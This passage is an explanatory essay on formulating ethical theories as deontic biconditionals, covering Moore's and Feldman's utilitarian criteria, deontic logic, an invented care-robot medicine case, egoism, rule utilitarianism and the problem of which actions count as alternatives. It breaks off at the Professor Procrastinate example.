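# Ethical theories as sets of deontic biconditionals

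## What a set of deontic biconditionals is

A normative ethical theory is a general account of which actions are right and which are wrong. Examples include utilitarianism, Kant's ethics, and the view that morality consists of God's commands. One of the most economical ways to state such a theory is as a short list of "if and only if" sentences, for example that an action is obligatory if and only if it meets one condition, and forbidden if and only if it meets another. Logicians call any statement of the form "A if and only if B" a biconditional, and "deontic" means "relating to duty". A deontic biconditional is therefore a statement that an action has a certain moral standing, called its deontic status, if and only if a stated condition holds.

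Fred Feldman's textbook *Introductory Ethics* (1978) made the format familiar to students, and it later passed into machine ethics, the attempt to give machines some grasp of right and wrong. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, cite Feldman and compress two theories into a line each. On utilitarianism, actions are obligatory just in case they maximise happiness, and forbidden exactly when they fail to. On the divine-command theory, an action is obligatory for humans if and only if God commands it. ("Just in case" is philosophers' idiom for "if and only if".)

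Put this way, a theory assigns a verdict to any action. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) comes close to this when it treats a moral theory as a set of principles that determine what is morally right and wrong. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) defines a moral principle mathematically, as a function that takes a state of the world and the options available in it and returns the subset of those options that are permissible. This subset also determines which options are obligatory, forbidden or neutral (neither obligatory nor forbidden). Suppose an agent must do exactly one of A, B and C. If the function returns only A, then A is obligatory and the other two are forbidden. If it returns A and B, then C is forbidden and A and B are neutral.

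One could in principle write a theory as a table that gives a verdict for every possible action, though nobody could finish it. Logicians call the contents of such a table the theory's extension. *GENETH*, a paper on a program that analyses ethical dilemmas, notes that an exhaustive list of instances will be difficult or impossible to give when the set of actions is large. A general condition replaces the table and also covers cases that nobody has met yet.

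### The two halves of "if and only if"

"A if B" means that B is a sufficient condition for A, so whenever B is true, A is true. "A only if B" means that B is a necessary condition for A, so A is never true without B. Either claim can be true while the other is false.

Oxygen is necessary for human life but not sufficient, since a planet may have plenty of oxygen and no people, so the "if" half of the biconditional fails. Being a bachelor is sufficient for being unmarried, but the "only if" half fails because widows are unmarried too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives an example where both halves hold, the traditional definition of a Cockney, by which everyone born within the sound of Bow Bells is a Cockney and nobody else is.

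Shaffer says in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* that the search for conditions of this kind is central to the orthodox picture of what analytic philosophers do. Such conditions are easy to get wrong. For example, "unmarried male" is not a full account of "bachelor", because a four-year-old boy is an unmarried male but not a bachelor.

An ethical theory needs both the "if" half and the "only if" half of a biconditional to give a verdict on every action. "An action is forbidden if it is torture for amusement" gives a good sufficient condition, but it doesn't settle whether shoplifting is forbidden. Most lists of prohibitions are made up of such sentences. We can use them to show that an action is forbidden, but never that it isn't, because an action missing from the list may still be wrong for some other reason. "An action is forbidden only if the agent could have done something else"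 gives a necessary condition. We can use it to show that an action isn't forbidden, because the agent had no alternative, but never to show that an action is forbidden.

### The schema and its two tests

Written out in full, the pattern is as follows. For every agent *a*, every context *c*, and every action *x* that is open to *a* in *c*:

- *x* is obligatory for *a* in *c* if and only if condition 1 holds;
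- *x* is forbidden for *a* in *c* if and only if condition 2 holds;
- *x* is neutral for *a* in *c* if and only if condition 3 holds.

Each theory fills in the three conditions differently. The context includes the circumstances of the action and, in some theories, the agent's beliefs about them. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* leaves beliefs out, and its principles determine what ought to be done regardless of what the agent knows. The alternatives are the actions open to an agent in a context, and the agent can do exactly one of them.

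Doing nothing is normally one of an agent's alternatives, and it has a deontic status like the rest. Blackson (2019), in *Prohibitions in Machines Ethics*, remarks drily that a machine that never acts never acts wrongly, so anyone who keeps building machines that can't act has already solved the problem of machine ethics. This holds for a toaster, which has no alternatives, but not for an agent that could have helped and instead stood still.

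A set of biconditionals must give every action a status, and no action more than one, before anyone asks whether the set is true. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) calls these requirements completeness and consistency, and adds two more: people should be able to follow the theory, and its verdicts should agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists.

A made-up hospital rule fails both tests. Under this rule, an action is obligatory for a nurse if and only if a doctor has ordered it, forbidden if and only if a doctor has prohibited it, and neutral if and only if a doctor has expressly left it to the nurse. Opening a window has no status if no doctor has ever mentioned it, and giving a sedative that one doctor has ordered and another has prohibited is both obligatory and forbidden.

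The gap is easy to close. Since "neutral" just means "neither obligatory nor forbidden", whoever writes the rule can define condition 3 as the failure of both conditions 1 and 2. This makes any set complete, but any action the writer forgot becomes permissible. It also doesn't solve the problem with the sedative, where conditions 1 and 2 overlap. Removing the overlap requires a substantive decision about which doctor takes precedence.

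Real theories have the same difficulty. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early twentieth century, proposed seven *prima facie* duties, among them keeping promises, repaying favours and avoiding harm, each of which a stronger duty can override. Ross offered no rule for ranking them beyond intuition. Anderson and colleagues point out that when two duties conflict, the theory is inconsistent if each duty is applied separately, because the same action is then both right and wrong, and incomplete if no single action is correct. They kept the duties and added a procedure for settling conflicts between them.

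Passing the tests of consistency and completeness alone does little to show that a theory is correct. A theory that made every action neutral would pass both. Anderson and colleagues grant that hedonistic act utilitarianism, which ranks actions by the net pleasure they are likely to produce, is consistent and complete, but they report that most ethicists still reject it because it can permit the violation of individual rights.

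### A circle of definitions

One status can be used to define the others. Blackson starts from "right", in the sense of "permissible". An act is then wrong if and only if it is not right, and obligatory if and only if not doing it is not right. Deontic logicians more often start from "obligatory". The definitions below follow the scheme in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), but replace "optional" with "neutral".

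| Status | Definition by way of "obligatory" | Other common words |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | It is obligatory not to do it | Impermissible, wrong, prohibited |
| Permissible | It is not obligatory not to do it | Permitted, right |
| Neutral | It is neither obligatory to do it nor obligatory not to do it | Optional |
| Omissible | It is not obligatory to do it | Non-obligatory |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*, definitions of this kind go back in Europe at least to William of Ockham, and Leibniz gave them explicitly. The division of everything into obligatory, forbidden and neither is older, because it follows from a finer division into five classes that Islamic thinkers had adopted by the eleventh century.

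An act is neutral if no duty requires or forbids it, but it can still matter morally. Writers have regularly called such acts "indifferent", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as a mistake. If a friend lends you an electric car, for example, you must return it on time with as much charge as it had. Returning it fully charged goes beyond the call of duty, so it is neutral, but it is hardly a matter of moral indifference.

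Someone who knew only these definitions could restate any verdict in other deontic terms but would still not know what to do. The definitions are circular, because they identify forbidden actions as those it is obligatory not to do, and identify those in turn as the forbidden ones. The lecture notes *Philosophy, Computing, and Artificial Intelligence* present utilitarianism as an attempt to get outside this circle. Its condition refers to the utility of an action's consequences, and one can describe how much pleasure an action brings about without using "obligatory" or any related word.

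Every informative theory must likewise put non-deontic terms on the right-hand side. The divine-command theory appeals to what God has in fact commanded. Virtue ethics is a harder case. Govindarajulu and colleagues summarise it as the view that the best action is the one a virtuous person would perform, which is circular if a virtuous person is just someone who does what is obligatory. Their paper follows Linda Zagzebski's version, which avoids this circularity. In her version, people identify moral exemplars through admiration and then study the exemplars' traits, so the theory rests on a psychological fact. This makes the account informative, even though admiration may not always pick out the right people.

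### What deontic logic settles and what it leaves open

Deontic logic is the study of how statements about duty follow from one another. Georg Henrik von Wright's work in 1951 established it as a branch of symbolic logic, after an isolated attempt by Ernst Mally in 1926. Its benchmark system, standard deontic logic, includes ordinary propositional logic and applies "it is obligatory that" to whole sentences, so "returning the car is obligatory for Jones" becomes "it is obligatory that Jones returns the car". The system adds three principles.

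- **Distribution.** If a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is obligatory, then its "then" part is obligatory. If it ought to be that a nurse who enters the ward has washed her hands, and she ought to enter the ward, then she ought to have washed her hands.
- **No conflicts.** If something is obligatory, its opposite is not.
- **Necessitation.** Whatever the system can prove is obligatory.

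Necessitation sounds strange because it makes "it rains or it doesn't" obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a convenience that keeps the system within a well-studied family of logics, and notes that critics contest all three principles. The system leaves out the tempting principle that whatever is obligatory happens, because people violate their obligations. Mally's system did contain that principle, which he accepted reluctantly because it followed from premises he could not fault.

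From distribution and necessitation one can derive a useful rule. Suppose it is provable that if *p* then *q*. By necessitation, that conditional is obligatory. By distribution, if *p* is obligatory, so is *q*. Obligations thus spread to whatever they logically require, and this exposes a fault that the tests of completeness and consistency miss when one applies them to actions one at a time. Take a rule on which it is obligatory to go to any patient who rings, forbidden to harm a patient, and neutral to do anything else that is harmless. Two patients ring together from opposite ends of the building. Going to the first has exactly one status, obligatory, and so does going to the second. But going to the first entails not going to the second, so it is obligatory not to go to the second, and this contradicts the no-conflicts principle. (Philosophers who believe in genuine moral dilemmas would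 blame the principle and keep the rule.)

So the logic can show that a theory is incoherent, but it can't replace a theory. Its standard interpretation posits a set of possible worlds and marks some of them as acceptable from the standpoint of a given world. Something is obligatory if it holds in all the acceptable worlds and permissible if it holds in at least one. The logic stipulates only that there is at least one acceptable world, so the conditions of a theory have to determine which worlds are acceptable.

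Some writers blur this distinction by using "deontic logic" for the logic and the moral rules together. In *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) want robots to perform only actions that are provably permissible in a deontic logic that humans have selected, which "formalizes an ethical code". In this sense of the term, choosing a logic means choosing a morality. Standard deontic logic contains no ethical code, so a utilitarian and a Kantian can both accept it.

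### The medicine case

An invented case illustrates the division of labour and allows a direct comparison of theories. A care robot has a single supply of medicine and three patients who could use it. It must take exactly one of three options. The numbers give the benefit to each patient on a common scale, where 0 means no better off than without the medicine. The outcomes are certain, and nobody has promised the patients anything.

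| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Option 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Option 3 (leave the medicine unused) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With three options and three statuses, there are 27 ways to give each option exactly one status, but only seven are coherent. The robot must take one option, so the three can't all be forbidden, and if two are forbidden, the third is obligatory. In the coherent assignments, one option is obligatory and the others are forbidden (three ways), two are neutral and one is forbidden (three ways), or all three are neutral. Standard deontic logic rules out the other twenty assignments, but it can't be used to choose among the seven because none of its principles refers to patients or benefits.

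## Feldman's method and the utilitarian criterion

To choose among the seven coherent assignments in the medicine case, we need a condition that refers to patients and benefits. The utilitarian condition is roughly that the right action is the one with the best results. Stating it precisely is harder than it looks, and the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore worked out much of the precise formulation decades before Feldman's textbook.

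### Moore's criterion

In *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) blames most disagreement in ethics on philosophers who try to answer a question before finding out exactly what it is. In the chapter *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, he argues that to call an action our absolute duty is to call it unique in value. He thinks this can only mean that the world as a whole will be better if we do it than if we do anything else. The action can't be the only valuable thing in the world, or the most valuable, since the same would have to be true of every other dutiful action. He concludes that our duty "can only be defined as" the action that will cause more good to exist than any possible alternative, and that a right or permissible action is one that "will not cause less good than any possible alternative".

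The word "any" is ambiguous here because it can mean "some" or "every". Moore meant that an action is right if no alternative would cause more good. But one could also take him to mean that an action is right unless every alternative would cause more good, in which case only the worst option is wrong. In the medicine case, option 2 produces a total benefit of 12. It is wrong on the first reading because option 1 produces 14, but right on the second because leaving the medicine unused produces 0.

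The word "defined" is also a problem. Moore famously argued that "good" can't mean "pleasant", because a person who knows that something is pleasant can still sensibly ask whether it is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* points out that the argument works equally well for "right" and "duty". If so, it counts against Moore's own definition, since one can sensibly ask whether the action that causes the most good is our duty.

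Moore's later book *Ethics* (1912) avoids this difficulty by making a claim about which actions are right without making one about what "right" means. The book opens with a theory that ranks actions by pleasure. Moore thought this theory close to the truth in some respects and quite false in others, and began with it because it helps distinguish several questions that people tend to confuse. On this theory, a voluntary action is right "whenever and only when" no other action open to the agent would have caused more pleasure, and wrong in all other cases.

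Moore then takes several pages to explain "more pleasure". He arranges all actions on a scale, from those that cause the greatest excess of pleasure over pain, through those where the two balance, down to those that cause the greatest excess of pain. One action can be higher than another in five ways. For example, both may cause an excess of pleasure, with the higher action causing more, or both may cause an excess of pain, with the higher action causing less. Moore says he can find no simple expression that fits all five cases accurately. But if we subtract each action's pain from its pleasure, we can simply say that the higher action has the higher number. The five cases are then like 5 against 2, 5 against 0, 5 against −3, 0 against −3 and −3 against −8. The totals include every effect, however remote, on every being that can feel, including animals and, if they exist, God and disembodied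 spirits.

Moore is equally careful about ties. Two actions may produce equal amounts of pleasure and more than anything else the agent could do, and then both are right and neither is a duty. He therefore gives three conditions:

- an action is right if and only if it causes at least as much pleasure as anything the agent could have done instead;
- it is a duty if and only if it causes more pleasure than anything the agent could have done instead;
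- it is wrong if and only if it causes less pleasure than something the agent could have done instead.

This is nearly the full set of deontic biconditionals, 66 years before Feldman. Moore lacks only a name for neutral actions, which he describes as those it is neither our duty to do nor our duty not to do.

Moore leaves two things vague. He assumes that pleasures and pains have sizes that can be added and subtracted, but doesn't explain how to weigh a toothache against an evening of music. He also counts an action as possible if the agent could have done it "if he had chosen", while admitting that it is sometimes out of a person's power to choose such an action. A nurse with a severe fear of needles, for example, could give an injection if she chose to, but may be unable to choose to. The injection still counts as one of her alternatives, and if it would have caused the most pleasure, she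 acts wrongly by not giving it. Moore says only that the theory leaves open whether anyone could ever have chosen differently.

### From slogan to biconditional

Feldman, who taught at the University of Massachusetts Amherst for more than forty years, wrote *Introductory Ethics* for students. It covers theories including act and rule utilitarianism, egoism, the categorical imperative and social contract theory. Oxford University Press still recommends it, in a reading list for a more recent textbook, as a reliable source on the major theories. Feldman's method is to start from what people loosely say, turn it into a biconditional and define the terms in the condition. He then works out what the theory implies for a particular case, and rejects or repairs the theory if that verdict is false.

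Utilitarianism's famous slogan, "the greatest happiness of the greatest number", is a noun phrase, so it can't be true or false, and it doesn't mention actions. Suppose we read it as an instruction to bring about as much happiness as possible for as many people as possible. In the medicine case, these two aims conflict. Option 1 produces the most happiness, 14 against 12, but patients B and C, who are the greater number, do better under option 2, where each gets 4 instead of 1. The slogan doesn't specify which aim takes priority.

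The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the slogan misleading because an action can make most people happier and still fail to do the most good, if the minority loses more than the majority gains. In a switch from option 1 to option 2, for example, B and C gain 6 points between them, but A loses 8.

John Stuart Mill's more careful formula, on which actions are right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness, has a different fault, which is that it makes rightness a matter of degree. Options 1 and 2 both promote happiness, so both are right to some extent, and the formula still doesn't determine whether the robot may choose option 2.

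Feldman's replacement is the principle that an act is right if and only if the agent had no alternative with higher utility. Lecturers still teach it in almost these words, as course notes from the University of San Diego show. The principle drops "the greatest number" and compares each act with the agent's alternatives. It can't be applied until its terms are defined.

An "act" is something a particular person does on one occasion. In this sense, a specific lie told to a landlord has a utility, but lying in general does not. Course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi use this focus on particular acts to distinguish act utilitarianism from rule utilitarianism, which evaluates rules first and then uses them to judge acts.

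"Utility" means the total pleasure an act would cause minus the total pain. The San Diego notes count it in "hedons", imaginary units of pleasure, with negative hedons for pain. One could define utility differently, for instance by leaving out animals or counting knowledge as well as pleasure. Each definition yields a different theory with its own verdicts.

An "alternative" is anything else the agent could have done. Moore's account will do for now, though Feldman came to think it inadequate. In *World utilitarianism*, Feldman (2012) credits the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda with raising a problem so serious that act utilitarianism needs to be fundamentally rethought. Feldman's 1986 theory was an attempt to do that.

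If we treat the benefits in the medicine case as utilities, option 1 is right because neither alternative has a utility above its 14. Options 2 and 3 are wrong because option 1 has a higher utility.

### Testing a theory by counterexample

Whether the verdict is true is another matter. In the original case nobody has promised the patients anything. Suppose now that the robot has solemnly promised B and C to divide the medicine evenly, which means choosing option 2. If it breaks the promise, B and C will be disappointed, and this costs them half a point each. Option 1 then totals 13, still one point ahead of option 2. The test runs as follows:

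1. If act utilitarianism is true, option 1 is right if and only if no alternative has higher utility.
2. No alternative to option 1 has higher utility.
3. Option 1 is not right, because it breaks a solemn promise for the sake of one point.
4. Therefore, act utilitarianism is not true.

The argument is valid, so the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If the theory were true, then given the facts about utility, option 1 would be right, which contradicts the third premise. Promises have long given act utilitarians trouble. Feldman (2012), in *On the extensional equivalence of simple and general utilitarianism*, ranks them with punishment as the source of two of the most important objections to the traditional theory. He reports the complaint that act utilitarianism would permit an agent to break a solemn promise for even a tiny gain in utility. In fact, the theory makes breaking the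 promise obligatory if doing so is better than every alternative.

Since the argument is valid, anyone who wants to keep the theory has to reject a premise. The first premise only states the theory, so the dispute is over the facts or the moral judgement.

A utilitarian who disputes the facts can point to Moore's insistence on remote effects. Patients who learn that the robot breaks promises will trust it less, and may stop telling it about their symptoms. If this does more than one further point of harm, option 2 scores higher and the case is no longer a counterexample. The critic can restore it by stipulating that nobody finds out, or that the lost trust does only a quarter of a point of harm. Even if the stipulated case is very rare, its rarity doesn't help the theory, because a biconditional has to hold in every possible case.

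Other utilitarians accept the facts but dispute the moral judgement. In his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism For and Against*, J. J. C. Smart was inclined to reject testing general principles against our feelings about particular cases. He was tempted to side with utilitarianism wherever it conflicts with common moral opinion. This view has some merit, since people have been confident in mistaken moral feelings before, for example about slavery. But someone who gives up judgements about cases needs another reason to prefer utilitarianism to its rivals, and Smart appealed to the feeling of benevolence.

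An action that meets the condition but isn't right is a counterexample to the "if" half of a biconditional, and a right action that doesn't meet the condition is a counterexample to the "only if" half. The textbook chapter *What Makes Things Right* considers killing an innocent person whose organs would save five others. If the killing would produce more utility than any alternative but is wrong, the "if" half is false. If leaving the person alone is right, although it does less good, the "only if" half is false too. The lecture notes *Philosophy, Computing, and Artificial Intelligence* use a similar case, in which hedonistic utilitarianism requires a bystander to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley.

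One false verdict refutes a theory, but no number of true ones can prove it, because there is always another case to check. Feldman (1978) accepts this, and says in *Morality and Ethics*, the opening chapter of his textbook, that moral philosophy is most useful for showing which principles are false. Moore wrote in 1912 that we can be much more certain that some proposed answers in ethics are false than that any particular one is true.

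Some familiar complaints about utilitarianism are not counterexamples. Nobody can add up all the pleasures and pains that an act will ever cause, but this doesn't show that any of utilitarianism's verdicts is false. Feldman (2006) insists in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* that a principle of this form only states alleged necessary and sufficient conditions and is not a procedure of any sort.

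### Three biconditionals from one

Feldman's sentence covers only "right", which here means "permissible". To obtain all three statuses, write U(*x*) for the utility of an action *x*. For every action *x* open to an agent in a context:

- *x* is obligatory if and only if U(*x*) > U(*y*) for every other alternative *y*;
- *x* is forbidden if and only if U(*y*) > U(*x*) for some alternative *y*;
- *x* is neutral if and only if no alternative has higher utility than *x* and at least one other alternative has the same utility.

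In words, an action is obligatory if everything else is worse, forbidden if something else is better, and neutral if it ties for best.

These conditions pass the tests of completeness and consistency because every action meets exactly one of them. If some alternative to an action is better, the action is forbidden, and it can't also be obligatory or neutral, since both require that no alternative be better. If no alternative is better, then either at least one is equally good, which makes the action neutral, or all are worse, which makes it obligatory.

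The proof assumes that for any two actions, either one has higher utility or they are equal. Some philosophers deny this. They would say that restoring one patient's sight and relieving another's chronic pain are such different goods that neither is better, but they aren't equal either. If those are the only two options, neither is obligatory because neither is better, neither is forbidden because neither is worse, and neither is neutral because they aren't equal. The set is then incomplete. Feldman's original sentence still makes both options right, since neither has an alternative with higher utility. The gap appears only when we divide the right actions into obligatory and neutral ones.

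The definitions also have the odd result that if an agent has only one available action, that action is obligatory. With no alternatives, it is trivially true that every alternative is worse. Moore's theory avoids this result because it applies only to voluntary actions, which he defines as those where the agent could have done something else.

In the medicine case, when no promises have been made, option 1 is obligatory and the other two are forbidden. A variant of the case adds a fourth option, which gives 8 points to A and 3 each to B and C.

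| | A | B | C | Total | Status without option 4 | Status with option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 14 | Obligatory | Neutral |
| Option 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Option 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Option 4 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 14 | – | Neutral |

Option 1 changes from obligatory to neutral although nothing about it has changed. The robot still has a duty to choose either option 1 or option 4, but no duty to choose one over the other. Only the total benefit counts here, so it makes no difference that option 4 spreads the benefit more evenly, which many people would prefer. If option 4 gave patient C 3.1 points instead of 3, the tie would break, making option 4 obligatory and option 1 forbidden.

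A common wording of act utilitarianism can give the wrong result when options tie. *What Makes Things Right* states the view as the claim that an action is the right thing to do if and only if it has a more positive effect on happiness than any other available action. This works as a condition for "obligatory". But if "right" means "permissible", nothing the robot can do in the four-option case is right, because options 1 and 4 tie for best. Moore warned against this formulation in 1912.

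### Actions beyond the call of duty

Since neutral actions must tie for best, almost no action goes beyond the call of duty under act utilitarianism. In the earlier example, you must return your friend's electric car with as much charge as it had. Most people think that returning it fully charged is generous and optional. On the three biconditionals, it is optional only if your friend's extra pleasure exactly equals your extra trouble. You must charge the car fully if the pleasure is even slightly greater and you could do nothing better instead, and you must not if the trouble is greater.

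Feldman considered it a serious problem that act utilitarianism seems to imply that there can't be any such actions. Florida International University's *Selected Criticisms of Mill, Hedonism, and Utilitarianism* quotes the passage. A utilitarian can answer that people who stop short of the best action usually don't deserve blame, and that we mistake the absence of blame for the absence of a duty. This explains some of our reactions, but it still implies that you act wrongly whenever you return a borrowed car with only the charge you owe when a full one would have done slightly more good.

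### When there is no best option

Moore writes that there must always be at least one right action. This doesn't follow from his criterion unless we also assume that one of the agent's options has results at least as good as those of any other, as is always the case with finitely many options.

Suppose that the robot's medicine gains strength in storage, and that the patients can wait indefinitely without suffering. Given on day *n*, the medicine produces a total benefit of 15 − 1/*n*, which is 14 on day 1, 14.5 on day 2 and about 14.67 on day 3. The total keeps rising but never reaches 15. Giving the medicine on any particular day is therefore forbidden, because giving it the next day would be better. Never giving it is also forbidden, because that produces 0, the worst result, which is what a robot that kept waiting for a better day would produce.

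Each option still has exactly one status, so the set is complete and consistent. But the robot can't avoid acting wrongly. The standard interpretation of deontic logic excludes this, because it requires at least one acceptable world. In that world the robot would either give the medicine on some day or never give it, and every one of these options is forbidden. If we define an obligatory action as one whose alternatives are all forbidden, every option here is also obligatory. With a finite list of options, this definition picks out the same actions as the condition above.

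A prohibition dilemma is a situation in which every available act is wrong. Johan Gustafsson shows in *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable* that a finite number of available acts is not enough to rule out these dilemmas. One must also assume that an agent can always satisfy the theory and that an act's status doesn't depend on which act the agent performs.

A utilitarian may reply that real agents never have infinitely many options, since patients die and medicines expire. This is a fair point about real cases, but the biconditionals were supposed to hold in all possible cases. The utilitarian could instead lower the standard, so that an act is right if and only if no alternative is better by more than, say, a tenth of a point. The robot may then give the medicine on day 10 or any later day. But the revised theory also permits an agent to choose a slightly worse option even when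 there is a best one and the agent knows which it is.

### Egoism

Egoism is the theory that each person ought to do what is best for himself or herself. Feldman's format expresses it with one change to the utilitarian sentence, so that an act is right if and only if the agent had no alternative with higher utility *for the agent*. The three biconditionals follow as before, and the same proof shows that they are complete and consistent.

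Clashes of interest do not make egoism contradictory, because the schema gives statuses to an action for a given agent. If two shipwrecked sailors swim for the last seat in a lifeboat, egoism makes it obligatory for each to take it, though only one can. But one sailor's taking the seat is a different action from the other's taking it, so no single action has two statuses. Smart mentions a different objection from the Australian philosopher Brian Medlin, that an egoist who urges everyone to be an egoist is urging rivals to act against the egoist's own interests. This is a good reason for an egoist not to promote egoism, but a biconditional can be true even if it is unwise to announce it.

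The medicine case provides a more damaging objection. If the robot is replaced with a nurse who has nothing to gain or lose from any of the three options, her own utility is the same in each, so all three tie for best and are neutral. It follows that she may leave the medicine in the cupboard while three patients go without it, which seems plainly false.

An egoist can reply that any real nurse would feel guilty or lose her job, and so has self-interested reasons to help. This disputes the facts of the case, and the critic can again change them by supposing that the nurse feels no guilt and nobody is watching. The egoist then has to say that such a nurse may leave the medicine where it is. Even where the reply succeeds, it awkwardly makes the nurse's duty to her patients depend on how bad she would feel about neglecting them.

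### Rule utilitarianism

Rule utilitarians try to keep the link between morality and happiness while avoiding verdicts like the one about the broken promise. George Berkeley wrote in 1712 that we should frame rules for the good of mankind but let the rules, not that good, directly shape what we do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) calls him arguably the first to hold such a view. Feldman's textbook discusses a version he calls "primitive" and then a more plausible one by the American philosopher Richard Brandt.

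A typical version of rule utilitarianism in the spirit of Brandt's consists of two sentences. An act is right if and only if the best moral code for the agent's society permits it. A code is the best if and only if its general acceptance would produce more utility than the general acceptance of any other code. Utility appears only in the second sentence, so an individual act can be right without having the best consequences. If two codes tie for the most utility, neither is the best, and the theory needs a rule for choosing between them when they disagree about an act. Brad Hooker, a leading defender of rule consequentialism, chooses the code closest to conventional morality.

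"Acceptance" matters a great deal because people who accept a code have to learn it, remember it and apply it with ordinary human weaknesses. A society that taught its children only to maximise utility would probably get a good deal of miscalculation and special pleading. A short list of rules that included "keep your promises" would probably do better. If we instead chose codes by what would happen if everyone obeyed them perfectly, a code with the single rule "maximise utility" would be very hard to beat, and rule utilitarianism would threaten to give the same verdicts as act utilitarianism.

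Rule utilitarianism therefore gives the verdict most people want in the promise case. The best code requires the robot to keep its word, and the extra point makes no difference. But in a case with higher stakes, patient A will die without the whole dose, while B and C have colds. If the best code contains the plain rule "keep your promises", the robot must divide the medicine evenly and let A die.

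Smart called this "rule worship". He argued that if a rule is meant to promote happiness, it makes no sense to follow it when we know that breaking it would promote happiness more. Rule utilitarians answer that the best code would contain a less crude rule that tells people to keep their promises except when this leads to disaster, and that nearly everyone can learn and apply this exception.

The critic can then ask why the exceptions should stop there. If we add one for every case in which breaking the promise does more good, the code turns back into "maximise utility". The defender again points to the burden of getting people to accept the code. A code with endless exceptions is hard to teach and easy to abuse, so the best code has only a few. This seems right, but such a code will still sometimes forbid the act that would do slightly more good, as in the choice between 13 and 12.

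Hooker, whose essay *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* also begins from Berkeley, has a more radical answer to Smart. He denies the assumption behind the charge of rule worship, that anyone who selects rules by their consequences must care above all about maximising the good. He thinks the best argument for rule-consequentialism is that it fits our considered moral judgements and ties them together. For him, then, it counts in the theory's favour that the robot keeps its promise even though this loses a point.

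## Which actions count as alternatives

The three utilitarian biconditionals compare an action with its alternatives, and so far we have counted anything else the agent could have done as an alternative. This worked in the medicine case because the robot has a short list of options and must take exactly one. Most agents have no such list, since they do several things at once and many of their projects take several steps over days or weeks. From the 1960s on, philosophers found that the utilitarian condition can lead to contradictions unless we specify which actions count as alternatives to which.

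### Castañeda's problem

Hector-Neri Castañeda published *A Problem for Utilitarianism* in 1968. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains his argument with a case from Fred Westphal. Tom, a teacher, is starting a class on a warm day. Opening the window would let in air, and shutting the door would keep out noise. Suppose doing both is worth 10, doing either alone is worth 6, and doing neither is worth 0.

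Castañeda took all utilitarians to accept that an action is obligatory if and only if everything else open to the agent is worse. Suppose the best thing Tom can do is open the window and shut the door, which is worth 10. He then ought to do both. By a common principle of deontic logic, someone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them, so Tom ought to open the window. But opening the window alone is worth only 6, so the utilitarian condition makes it forbidden.

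Castañeda's argument still works if we distinguish opening the window from opening it and leaving the door open, and grant that only the latter is worth 6. If Tom ought to open the window and also ought to shut the door, then each must do more good than anything else open to him, including the other. Opening the window would have to be better than shutting the door, and vice versa, which is impossible. Supposing that Tom would in fact do both doesn't help. Opening the window, shutting the door and doing both would then all lead to the same result, worth 10, so they would tie for best and doing both would be neutral.

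Castañeda blamed the "only if" half of the biconditional and proposed removing it. Without it, utilitarians can show that some actions are obligatory, but can never show that an action is not obligatory. He thought it was an open question whether they could find another necessary condition to replace it.

### Alternatives that exclude one another

The Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström had a less drastic solution. He had argued in a 1966 book that two actions are alternatives, in the morally relevant sense, only if the agent can't do both. Tom can both open the window and shut the door, so neither action is an alternative to the other and neither has to be better. The schema at the start of this reference already includes this requirement, since it requires that an agent can do exactly one of the alternatives.

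Many different lists of actions meet this requirement, however. "Open the window" and "leave it shut" exclude each other, and so do the four combinations of window and door. Holly Goldman, who later published as Holly Smith, showed in 1978 that the choice of list can matter a great deal. In her example, Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. Changing lanes there is illegal and would disrupt traffic, though less so if she also accelerated. If she accelerated without changing lanes, she would hit the truck. We can give the four combinations these values:

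| | Doesn't accelerate | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in lane | 10 | −100 |
| Changes lanes | 2 | 4 |

Jones is going to change lanes without accelerating. Suppose also that she wouldn't accelerate even if she stayed in lane, and would change lanes even if she accelerated. If her alternatives are to stay in lane or to change lanes, staying leads to 10 and changing to 2, so she ought to stay. If her alternatives are to accelerate or not, accelerating leads to 4 and not accelerating to 2, so she ought to accelerate. But a driver who stayed in lane and accelerated would crash into the truck.

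Goldman concluded that when we ask what an agent ought to do at a given moment, we shouldn't treat anything she is freely doing at that moment as fixed. Each alternative has to be a combination that settles everything she does at that moment. If the four combinations are the alternatives, Jones ought to stay in lane and not accelerate, and the other three combinations are forbidden.

This determines how finely to divide what an agent does at one moment, but not how far into the future each alternative should extend.

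### Professor Procrastinate

Dag Prawitz and Westphal tried to answer Castañeda by attaching a time to each action. If Tom opens the window at nine o'clock and shuts the door a minute later, the alternatives to each action are only the other things he could have done at that time. Harold Zellner pointed out in 1972 that this doesn't remove the contradiction, because the first step of the best plan may do harm if the agent isn't going to take the second.

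The best-known case of this kind is Professor Procrastinate, which Goldman invented in 1978. *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter 1986) gave it the form most writers now use. An editor invites Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. If he accepted, he could write the review, but he would keep putting it off, and the book would go unreviewed. If he declined, the editor would find someone less suitable.

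| Course of action | Value |
|---|---|
| Accept and write the review | 10 |
| Decline | 0 |
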